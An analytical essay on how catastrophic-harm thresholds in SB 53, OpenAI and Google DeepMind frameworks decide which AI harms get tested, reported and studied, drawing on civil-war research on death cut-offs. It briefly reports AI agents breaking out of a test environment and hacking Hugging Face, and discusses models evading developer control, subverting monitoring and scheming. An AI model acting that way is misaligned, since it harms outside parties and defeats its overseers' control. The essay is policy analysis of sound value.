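# How threshold definitions of catastrophic harm shape what AI safety frameworks can detect

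## What a harm threshold is and where AI safety relies on one

A harm threshold is a rule under which an event or a risk counts only if its harm reaches a stated level. AI companies use harm thresholds to choose which dangers to test their models for. Legislators use them to decide what those companies must report, and editors of incident databases use them to decide what to record and how to rate its severity. The number in the rule, such as 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars, is its cut-off. Drafters must also make five other choices, any of which can matter more than the cut-off.

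California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53, contains a good example of a harm threshold. The act covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires the largest of these developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The act's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must result from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things, and the act makes a few exceptions.

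### The six components

The harms that count are death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. Violations of privacy or civil rights do not count at any scale. Psychological harm counts only if it amounts to "serious injury", which the act does not define.

The act's threshold is two cut-offs joined by "or", and the act does not allow them to be combined. An incident that injures 45 people and destroys 900 million dollars of property does not meet the threshold because it falls below both cut-offs.

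The act adds up harm within a single incident. It does not define "incident" in general, and Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the act has no provision for adding related incidents together.

A time window is the period within which harms must fall to count toward the same total. SB 53 doesn't state one. It gives developers 15 days to report a reportable incident after discovering it, but that deadline doesn't determine whether a victim who dies eight months later is counted. A drafter can leave out the window without noticing. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) offers a template that makes the omission hard to miss, with four slots to fill in: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event is the harm, and over what period the count runs.

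The model must "materially contribute" to the harm in one of three ways. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

Last come the exclusions. SB 53 leaves out risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model working with other software where the model did not materially contribute. (That last exclusion only restates the causal test.)

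Suppose a fraud ring uses a frontier model to drain 1.2 billion dollars from 40,000 bank accounts over six months. The harm is of the right kind and the total is above the cut-off. But if members of the ring directed the model at each step, the theft had human oversight and probably falls outside the definition, however large the sum. If the model ran unattended, the causal link holds, and the outcome depends on whether the thefts count as one incident of 1.2 billion dollars or 40,000 incidents averaging 30,000 dollars each. The act doesn't specify which, and it sets no time window for deciding whether thefts spread over six months can be counted together. Of the six components, SB 53 states only the numerical cut-off exactly.

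### Possible harm and realised harm

The definition above concerns a *risk*, meaning harm that might happen, while other harm thresholds apply to harm that has already happened. The difference is easy to overlook when both use the same figures, but they require different evidence. Applying a threshold to possible harm requires a forecast of how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Applying one to realised harm requires a casualty count and an account of what caused the harm. A model can exceed a 50-person threshold for possible harm before it has hurt anyone, but it exceeds the same threshold for realised harm only at the fifty-first casualty.

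Company safety frameworks deal with possible harm. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in the original August 2024 edition of that survey used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its capability thresholds on a harm threshold. The company first defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its staff then write threat models, which describe how a model's ability could lead to harm of that size, and use each one to identify an ability they can test for.

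Two other criteria in the same document serve part of the purpose of SB 53's causal link and exclusions. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and only if the harm is immediate or irremediable. A harm that builds up slowly and can still be remedied fails the second criterion, however large it eventually becomes.

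These thresholds can take effect before anyone is hurt. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This capability made stronger safeguards mandatory.

OpenAI also uses a much lower harm threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. That threshold is more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage from one incident, and the document notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A scenario with 500 deaths is above this threshold but below the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. The higher threshold may not last, since OpenAI said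 in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Reporting laws deal mostly with realised harm. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require that harm has occurred: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. One injured person is enough for the first two, far below the 50 in the act's other definition. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert monitoring, doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act also ties its "serious incident" mainly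 to realised harm, according to the comparison of the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

Incident databases can apply a harm threshold both when editors decide whether to admit an event and when someone rates its severity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, admits alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment, with no minimum size. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm. An event admitted under a broad rule can still fall below the threshold for a severe rating. Gomez and colleagues scored two incidents, the mass production of sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm among chatbot users, on a scale where level 4 means severe and level 5 catastrophic. Both reached level 3 in several categories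 of harm but level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, fit neither group neatly because they involve a real event but only possible harm. Definitions differ on how close to harm an event must come to count. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes this difference and calls near misses a valuable source of learning.

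### Two ways to go wrong

A threshold that is too high misses events that serve as warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the act, loss of control is reportable when it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform ordinarily causes neither.

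Yet the company treated the event as a serious warning. Constantin reported that it paused about two weeks of training and required a new monitoring system for its most capable models, adding roughly 20% in computing. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This is one case, and it can be cited only because it became public by another route.

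A threshold that is too low makes serious events hard to find among trivial ones. Suppose officials in a hypothetical office correctly flag 90% of the serious reports they receive and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. With a high threshold, they receive 100 reports a year, 5 of them serious, and flag about 9, of which roughly half are serious. With a low threshold, they receive 10,000 reports, 10 of them serious, and flag about 510, of which only 9 are serious. If the office can investigate only 50 cases a year and has no better way to rank the flagged reports, it will investigate about one serious event on average with the low threshold, compared with four or five with the high one.

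Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where automated monitors raise alerts faster than people can check them. Gomez and colleagues found an extreme form of it with harms that never stop. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the mere presence of such harm set off a trigger, the trigger would always be on and officials couldn't use it to decide when to act, but a trigger that ignored the harm would miss the problem entirely. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally, as banks already do with fraud losses.

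A threshold set too low is easier to notice than one set too high. An office that receives too many reports can count them, but one that receives too few has no record of what it missed and has to learn of it from journalists or from the next, larger event. Complaints about low thresholds will therefore probably arrive sooner and with better figures than complaints about high ones, and anyone revising a threshold in response to complaints should allow for that.

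### The case for having a threshold

The flood of reports in the example above is the main reason to think a law or framework needs a harm threshold, and the same reasoning applies to attention in general. OpenAI uses this argument to justify its own high threshold, saying that it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

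Another reason is legal certainty, because a company that faces penalties needs to know in advance what the duty covers. Gomez and colleagues criticize SB 53's figures for leaving out harms of moderate size, but grant that they provide clear trigger points, unlike the EU's "serious harm to a person's health", which gives developers no measurable standard of seriousness. They prefer the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which use several modest figures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours' duration and 100,000 euros of financial impact. However, figures don't resolve disputes over the other terms in a definition. The fraud ring's lawyers would dispute "single incident" and "meaningful human oversight" rather than the sum of 1.2 billion dollars.

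Thresholds also limit the burden of reporting on both developers and the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose "trust but verify" approach underlies SB 53, aimed to weigh safeguards against the value of innovation, and the legislature's findings refer to targeted interventions and to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review every critical safety incident report developers submit, so each extra report takes up officials' time. This is a good argument for having some threshold for mandatory reports, but a weaker one for keeping sub-threshold incidents out of every record, because logging an incident takes far less work than investigating it.

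### Why a definition affects what anyone can detect

Whether a statute calls a harm catastrophic determines what people do next, even though the harm itself is the same. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition of an incident affects what organisations monitor, report, classify and investigate, and Gomez and colleagues describe how a gap at one of these steps carries over to the next. Nobody can score a harm that lacks a definition, so such a harm cannot trigger a threshold.

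The gap first appears in testing. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if its staff can trace a causal path to severe harm and can build or adopt a test that follows that path. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. Manipulation is also one of the areas where Gomez and colleagues found that existing severity scales fit worst. The company believes that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before it. That may well be right, but detection then depends on that monitoring and on someone having defined what it should look for.

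At the reporting stage, the threshold determines whether officials must be told about an incident. OpenAI's internal incident plan deliberately covers more than the law does, and staff later check whether any law requires them to report each incident. A company may therefore fully investigate an incident that falls below the threshold without any official learning of it.

Outsiders' later research depends on which incidents are reported to the government and what the government releases. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The act does not require the office to publish that summary, and the developers' own reports are exempt from California's public records law. If the first summary listed no incidents, a reader could not tell whether the year had been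 safe or the threshold had been too high to capture the harm that occurred. Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as absence of harm. Public databases fill part of the gap, but they rely on the news, so they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse ones.

This is especially awkward for SB 53, because the act is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement it. They say that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. A harm threshold filters that evidence before anyone has analysed it, and the filtering is hard to undo. Analysts can raise the cut-off later to see what changes, but they cannot lower it if the smaller events were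 never recorded. Because records of smaller wars had been kept, conflict researchers were able to learn that moving a death threshold changes which wars appear in their data and which risk factors seem to matter.

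## What happened when conflict researchers changed the death threshold

Researchers who study the causes of war work from lists of wars, and the people who compile those lists have to decide how many deaths make a conflict count. Much of this research uses data from two projects. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden records an armed conflict involving a state for each calendar year in which the fighting causes at least 25 battle-related deaths, and classes it as a war in years with at least 1,000. The older Correlates of War project uses 1,000 as its minimum.

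Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) lists 65 conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in 2025, of which 13 were wars, with at least 1,000. The number of conflicts was the highest since the data begin in 1946, while the number of wars was the highest since 1992. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts battle deaths in the 65 conflicts at about 153,000. Each of the 52 smaller conflicts killed fewer than 1,000 people in battle, so raising the cut-off from 25 to 1,000 removes four-fifths of the conflicts but at most about a third of the deaths.

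The trend also depends on the cut-off. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) reported 59 conflicts in 2023, nine of them wars, so by 2025 the number of conflicts had risen by 10% and the number of wars by 44%. The comparison is rough because Uppsala revises its figures for earlier years. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) put deaths from organised violence in 2024 at nearly 160,000, while Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) gives the program's figure for that year as 187,000. A revision of that size can retroactively move a conflict over a cut-off.

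Correlates of War kept its cut-off at 1,000 deaths but changed the rest of its rule. In *What Is Civil War?*, Sambanis (2004) counted at least three sets of changes. In 1982 the project's editors required 1,000 deaths a year for a civil war. By 1994 they allowed a war to reach 1,000 over several years, and around 2000 they moved some colonial and imperial wars into the civil war list. Sarkees, one of the project's researchers, told Sambanis that the project had never dropped the yearly requirement and that poor editing had misled readers. Sambanis was not persuaded. He replied that if both projects required 1,000 deaths a year, their lists should nearly match, yet one listed two civil wars in Cambodia and the other listed four.

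By his count, totaling deaths over several years had added only two wars to the list for 1816 to 1979, so the change itself did little harm. But many researchers still believed they were using the yearly rule.

### Twelve lists of civil wars

Sambanis wanted to know whether such differences affect conclusions about what causes civil war. He fitted the same statistical model to 12 codings of when civil wars began, for the years 1960 to 1993. Each observation was one country in one year, and the outcome was whether a civil war started. The model included income, economic growth, population, ethnic diversity, type of government, political instability, oil exports, terrain and a few other conditions. Apart from small gaps where a list of wars ended early, only the coding changed between runs.

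The lists disagreed a good deal. Among the nine whose totals Sambanis compared, the shortest had 58 war starts and the longest had 116. The correlation between pairs of lists ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, where 1 would mean that both recorded exactly the same starts in the same years. The highest correlation was between two editions of Correlates of War. Some of the disagreement was only about dates. When Sambanis compared the years in which countries were at war, instead of the years in which wars began, the lowest correlation rose to 0.53. Still, many wars appeared in only one of the dozen lists.

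Income per person had the most consistent association with war starts. Richer countries had fewer in all 12 regressions, although the size of the estimate varied almost threefold. The results for population were about as consistent. The estimate for ethnic diversity varied more, from just below zero to 0.524, and was statistically significant with only one of the 12 lists. (An estimate is usually called significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, which measures how much it could vary by chance.) A researcher who used the list by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin would have found no sign that ethnic diversity matters for the start of civil wars, while one who used the list of all armed conflicts would have found a strong association.

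The estimate for oil exports ranged from −0.060 to 0.371. The estimate for growth was never significant and changed sign in about half of the regressions. This is possibly because war itself affects growth, so dating a war wrongly by a year can make its effect look like a cause. The estimates for political instability were always positive and mostly significant, and Sambanis judged this variable sensitive to the coding "to a much lesser extent" than ethnic diversity or oil.

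He then ran the 12 regressions again, counting a new war even if another was already under way in the same country. Population lost its significance with one list, which Patrick Regan had compiled with a cut-off of 200 deaths. Sambanis took this as a sign that population had looked important partly because of the 1,000-death cut-off, which a populous country reaches more easily than a small one. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it rests on one regression out of 24. Population was significant with the same list in the first round, and it was clearly significant in both rounds with the lowest cut-off, 25 deaths.

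Results for the length of wars were even less stable. Income was the most consistent predictor of whether a war would start, but higher income predicted shorter wars with the Uppsala list and longer wars with two other lists.

This shows how much coding rules can matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the death threshold, because the 12 lists also use different rules for when a war begins and ends and whether colonial wars count.

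### The same coders at two cut-offs

Two of the 12 lists come much closer to a controlled comparison. Nils Petter Gleditsch and colleagues coded both from the Uppsala data. One includes only wars, with at least 1,000 deaths in a year, and the other includes all armed conflicts with at least 25. The table gives Sambanis's estimates for five risk factors, with standard errors in brackets. In the first round, he dropped the years in which a country was already at war, and in the second he kept them and counted overlapping wars.

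| Risk factor | Wars only, first round | All conflicts, first round | Wars only, second round | All conflicts, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | −0.039 (0.020) | −0.047 (0.018) | −0.056 (0.023) | −0.054 (0.016) |
| Population | 0.111 (0.033) | 0.090 (0.032) | 0.143 (0.035) | 0.133 (0.033) |
| Ethnic diversity | 0.317 (0.258) | 0.524 (0.180) | 0.391 (0.277) | 0.591 (0.169) |
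| Political instability | 0.263 (0.126) | 0.228 (0.104) | 0.284 (0.119) | 0.134 (0.094) |
| Oil exports | 0.204 (0.145) | 0.170 (0.150) | 0.240 (0.141) | 0.302 (0.116) |

In both rounds, ethnic diversity is statistically significant when all conflicts are counted, but not when only wars are. Sambanis argued that the death threshold must explain such differences, because the same team had coded both lists. Using the same team rules out differences between coders, but the results could still differ by chance.

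In the first round, the ratio of the ethnic diversity estimate to its standard error is 1.2 for wars and 2.9 for all conflicts. Part of the increase comes from having more events, which shrinks the standard error from 0.258 to 0.180. If the estimate had stayed at 0.317 and only the standard error had shrunk, the ratio would have been 1.8, just short of significance. If only the estimate had risen, the ratio would have been 2.0, just enough for significance. Someone who concludes from the difference in significance that ethnic diversity causes small conflicts but not wars is therefore partly mistaking a change in sample size for a change in causes.

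The two estimates differ by 0.21, which may be due to chance. If they were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.31. The true standard error is smaller because the wars are also in the longer list, but the estimates would have to be correlated at about 0.95 for the difference to pass the usual significance test. The figures are therefore compatible with ethnic diversity mattering just as much for wars as for smaller conflicts.

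Political instability goes the other way. In the second round, including the smaller conflicts cuts its estimate by about half, from 0.284 to 0.134, and it stops being significant. The larger sample can't explain this, because more events make a real association easier to detect. The drop looks like a real difference between what starts wars and what starts lesser fighting, but the first round barely shows it. There the estimate falls only from 0.263 to 0.228 and remains significant. The best-controlled comparison in the paper therefore establishes that the cut-off changes which risk factors a researcher would report as significant. It also suggests that the cut-off changes which risk factors matter, though it doesn't establish this for any one of them.

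### How other published findings fared

Anderson and Worsnop (2016), in *Fatality Thresholds, Causal Heterogeneity, and Civil War Research*, surveyed the civil war literature and found that scholars rarely tested their findings at more than one death threshold. Nearly half of those who did found that their results changed. The share may be different for findings that were never tested this way, because the scholars who ran the test may have had some reason to expect their results to change.

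In their own example, the link between illegal drugs and the intensity of conflict varied with the threshold. They proposed that this happens because rebels' decisions to turn to drug cultivation depend on how the war is going. Drugs may then be partly a result of the fighting, and a researcher who compares only major wars may see a different relationship from one who includes small insurgencies. Anderson and Worsnop had argued in a 2013 workshop paper on the same problem, *Not All Intrastate Violence is Civil War*, that scholars should stop looking for the correct cut-off and report their findings across a range of cut-offs.

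Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019) conducted the largest set of replications in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*. They replaced the list of wars in each of six published studies with their own. They define civil war as a rupture of sovereignty, meaning a violent challenge to the government's position as the country's final authority, and the number of deaths is only one of several criteria.

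Conflict researchers had practical reasons to distrust a strict yearly count. The Uppsala data show some form of conflict in Colombia from 1964 to 2013, but deaths reached 1,000 in only ten of those years, spread over six separate spells. A researcher who applies the 1,000-death threshold mechanically would therefore count six wars, although most Colombians would probably say there was one.

The main findings held in two of the six studies and failed in four. One of the two, Colgan's study of oil-producing states, found that civil war makes a change of regime more likely in autocracies but that oil income doesn't alter this effect. The other linked civil war to inequality between ethnic groups. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl noticed that the key conditions in both studies, such as whether a country is an oil state, change little from year to year, so it matters less if two lists date a war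 differently.

A study by Lai and Thyne, who had found that civil war reduces education spending and school enrolment, was among those that failed. With the new list, the effect on spending vanished and the effect on enrolment was no longer significant. Lai and Thyne had already found that their results in the Uppsala data depended on the threshold. The damage appeared with a cut-off of 1,000 deaths but not with one of 25, which they thought unsurprising because only larger conflicts were likely to do that much harm to a school system. Their study treats war as the cause rather than the outcome, so a low cut-off can hide a real effect by including conflicts too small to produce it.

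"Failed" covers very different kinds of results. Koubi and Böhmelt had found that excluding ethnic groups from power raises the risk of civil war more in richer countries. In one version of their model, changing the list barely changed the estimate, from 0.0247 to 0.0253. But the standard error rose from 0.0101 to 0.0130, probably because the new list has fewer war starts, so the estimate was no longer significant by the usual standard. The new data make the finding less certain but don't contradict it.

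Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl describe their selection of studies as random, but they also say that they picked Colgan's study because of how it counted wars, so four out of six is not a failure rate for the field. They also replaced the whole definition of civil war, so their results show the combined effect of changing several coding rules. The death threshold accounts for only part of that effect, and perhaps a small part.

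### How a cut-off can reverse the ranking of causes

Suppose that AI incidents have two causes. Chatbots giving bad medical advice cause 100 incidents a year, of which 1% are large, and AI agents with access to industrial control systems cause 20 a year, of which 20% are large. Two databases could record these incidents without error and still rank the causes differently. The one with a low cut-off contains all 120 incidents, so chatbots look five times worse than agents. The one with a high cut-off contains only the large incidents, one from chatbots and four from agents, so agents look four times worse.

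The number of a cause's incidents above a cut-off is its total number of incidents multiplied by the share that exceed the cut-off. Raising the cut-off doesn't change the total, but it reduces the share, and does so faster for some causes than for others. Here A has 100 incidents and B has 20, so the ranking reverses once B's share is more than five times A's. Suppose 10% of A's incidents and 50% of B's exceed an intermediate cut-off. Each cause then has ten incidents above it, and an analyst using that cut-off would report that the two are equally dangerous.

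This can happen only if what makes incidents frequent differs from what makes them severe. There is some evidence of this for civil wars. In *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars*, Lacina found that the conditions that predict how many people die in a civil war seem quite different from those that predict whether one starts. Democracy was more strongly associated with fewer deaths than economic development was, although income is the most consistent predictor of a war's start. Lacina also found that ethnically homogeneous countries may have deadlier conflicts. If so, ethnic diversity would behave somewhat like cause A, producing more conflicts but a smaller share of large ones, and its association with conflict would weaken as the threshold rose. Sambanis's estimates offer some support for this. Webster (2019) likewise argued that the start of a civil conflict and its escalation into war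 need separate explanations.

Other researchers think the field already splits wars into too many classes. Cunningham and Lemke, in *Combining Civil and Interstate Wars* (2013), analysed wars within and between states together and found that most conditions had similar effects on both. They questioned whether there was a compelling reason to study the two separately. Their argument is about kinds of war, not sizes, so it doesn't directly answer Lacina or Webster, but the same worry applies to death thresholds. Every split leaves fewer events in each class, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a difference in causes.

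The invented example also has this weakness. In the low-cut-off database, incidents split 100 to 20 between the two causes, which would almost never happen by chance. The high-cut-off database has only five incidents, split four to one. If the two causes were equally likely to produce large incidents, five incidents would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 38% of the time. A safety agency that cares about large incidents would be right to look at the high cut-off, but it would need several more years of data to trust the result.

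### How far the comparison carries to AI

The arithmetic of causes A and B applies to any kind of event, including AI incidents. The gaps between thresholds are also similar: Uppsala's two are forty times apart, and the two in OpenAI's documents, more than 50 deaths and thousands of deaths, are at least that far apart. The conflict research gives good reason to expect that a list of AI incidents based on one of OpenAI's thresholds would point to different dangers from a list based on the other.

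Nobody can yet test this for AI as Sambanis did for war. His lists had between 58 and 116 war starts over 34 years, and even then some risk factors appeared under some coding rules but not others. Very few AI incidents, if any, have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. With so few events above the threshold, researchers can't use regression to identify which conditions make them more likely.

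It is also hard to estimate how likely such events are from a record that contains none. If five years passed without an AI incident above some catastrophic cut-off, an analyst who assumed a constant rate could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.6 a year, or six catastrophes a decade. Even assuming a constant rate is too strong, because the models in use at the end of the five years would be far more capable than those at the start. This is less of a problem for conflict researchers when they pool decades of data, although Sambanis found that his results changed somewhat with the period he analysed.

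Anyone studying AI catastrophes therefore has to rely on near misses and sub-threshold incidents, and assume that these share causes with the large events that haven't happened. That assumption is sometimes sound. In the Uppsala data, income has almost the same association with wars as with all armed conflicts, so a researcher who had seen only the combined data would have been right about wars too. The same inference may fail for political instability. Conflict researchers can check whether it holds for each factor because they have data on both wars and smaller conflicts.

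There is also less reason to expect a large AI incident to grow out of a small one. Civil wars often escalate from lower levels of violence, so a threshold of 25 deaths can detect some of them early, but an attack with an engineered pathogen might cross every threshold at once.

For now, the case for treating a small AI incident as a warning has to be based on how the incident happened. A model that caused a catastrophe by escaping its developer's control would have to do something like what the agents in the Hugging Face hack did. That is a reason to take the hack seriously, regardless of how much harm it caused.

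## Choosing which harms to count and where to set the cut-off

There are too few large AI incidents on record to derive a cut-off from past cases, and the people who write harm thresholds have chosen very different numbers. California's legislators chose 50 people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "catastrophic risk" for widespread and significant harm "such as several million fatalities". If "several" means three, the second number is 60,000 times the first.

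Some of the definitions in between come from work on safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote one by Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an early paper on safety cases for advanced AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) contains another, which the outside reviewers wrote for their own use. The table uses the same reviewers' summaries of New York's RAISE Act and of a severity scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. For the EU's "systemic risk", it uses Chin's summary of the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

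| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| RAISE Act, "catastrophic harm" | More than 50 killed or severely injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damages or losses |
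| UK severity scale, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds in economic impact |
| Reviewers of the Google DeepMind safety case, "severe harm" | More than 100 killed, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in economic impact |
| Clymer and colleagues, "catastrophic harm" | Thousands killed | Billions of dollars in damages |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
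| Chin, "catastrophic risk" | Several million killed, as an example | No number |
| Google DeepMind, "severe harm" | No number | No number |
| EU, "systemic risk" | No number | No number |

Some of the variation between thresholds is reasonable because they trigger different responses. When a model reaches a "Critical" capability under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. SB 53's definition mainly determines which risks a company must assess and describe, which is far less demanding. A drafter can reasonably set a higher cut-off for a more demanding response. This argument supports the order of the thresholds but not any particular number. OpenAI's reason for its high threshold, that the worst risks deserve attention in proportion to their size, would support 10,000 deaths as well as it supports "thousands".

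Several of the numbers are also based on others. OpenAI repeats SB 53's figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* because it wrote that document to comply with the act, and the reviewers based theirs on the RAISE Act and the UK scale. The agreement around 50 to 100 people and $1 billion is therefore weak evidence that those numbers are right.

An auditor has to establish which definition governs the decision at hand. SB 53's definition governs the framework that the act requires, even if a company uses a different number for its own purposes. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also keeps two documents, the voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said it wrote to meet SB 53.

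OpenAI plans to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework* and may change the numbers in it. The company's August 2026 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, doesn't mention the figures for severe harm.

### How SB 53 went from 100 people to 50

In July 2025, the bill's cut-off was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. By the next hearing, on September 11, legislators had lowered the casualty figure to 50 and kept the dollar figure, according to the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

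Halving the cut-off widened the bill to cover incidents with 51 to 100 victims. The committee's list of the main changes doesn't mention or explain this. It includes only ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large companies from $100 million to $500 million.

Other edits to the same definition did narrow it. The July version covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack or that committed certain crimes with "limited human intervention". By September the model had to carry out the attack or the crime with no meaningful human oversight. Legislators also removed the words that had let harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" count alongside harm from a single incident. The lower number may have been a concession in exchange for the narrower wording, though nothing in the committee's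 list supports this.

The effect of halving the cut-off from 100 victims to 50 depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. If the number of incidents with more than a given number of victims is inversely proportional to that number, halving the cut-off doubles the incidents above it, and raising it from 50 to 2,000 divides them by 40. If large incidents are rarer, with the count falling in proportion to the number of victims raised to the power 1.5, the factors are about 2.8 and 250. Nobody knows which curve fits AI harms, so a drafter who knew exactly how many incidents an agency could handle each year still couldn't calculate the right cut-off from that.

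Legislators did not schedule any review of these figures. Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the list in AGORA's text does not include "catastrophic risk". With inflation at 3% a year, the $1 billion cut-off will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years, a fall of about a quarter, while the cut-off of 50 people will stay the same. Drafters can avoid this by linking the dollar amount to a price index.

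Restatements of the definition also tend to omit part of it. The committee's July summary gives the cut-off as more than 100 deaths, and its September summary gives it as more than 50, although both versions of the bill also count serious injuries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise refers to more than 50 fatalities without mentioning injuries. Elsewhere it adopts the act's definition by reference, so the omission probably has no legal effect. But an employee who relied on that sentence alone would overlook an attack that blinded 60 people and killed none.

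### A safety case that did not define severe harm

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months and found no definition of "severe harm" in it.

A separate Google DeepMind paper from the same year does discuss the term, describing severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It deliberately leaves the exact threshold open because, it argues, society should decide which harms are severe. This reasoning has some merit, since a company that picks a cut-off is deciding how much risk other people should bear. The reviewers replied that, until society reaches a consensus, the company must at least state what scale of harm its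 argument covers, because outsiders cannot review a claim whose central term is undefined.

The reviewers' argument is stronger. A company can state a working definition without claiming to speak for society, and it can test its argument against several definitions if it doesn't want to choose one. Leaving the term undefined also helps whoever is claiming that a model is harmless. Evidence that a model can't kill thousands of people doesn't show that it can't cause a $2 billion loss, and readers who don't know the threshold can't tell which of these claims they are being asked to accept.

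The one limit in Google DeepMind's paper is that a harm that happens regularly is not severe. A self-driving car crash doesn't count, because fatal crashes with human drivers happen all the time. The problem is that a harm can drop out of the definition by becoming common. If cyberattacks by AI systems began to cost $1 billion every month, each new attack would be harder to classify as severe than the first.

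The reviewers wrote their own working definition, which counted a harm as severe if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

### Three events under three definitions

The differences between these definitions are easiest to see with specific events. Suppose each event in the table comes from one incident and satisfies every other legal condition, so only the kind and amount of harm matter.

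| Event | SB 53 | Reviewers' definition | OpenAI's 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people seriously injured, none killed | Meets it | Does not | Does not |
| 300 people killed | Meets it | Meets it | Does not |
| $3 billion of lost output, no property loss | Does not | Meets it | Does not |

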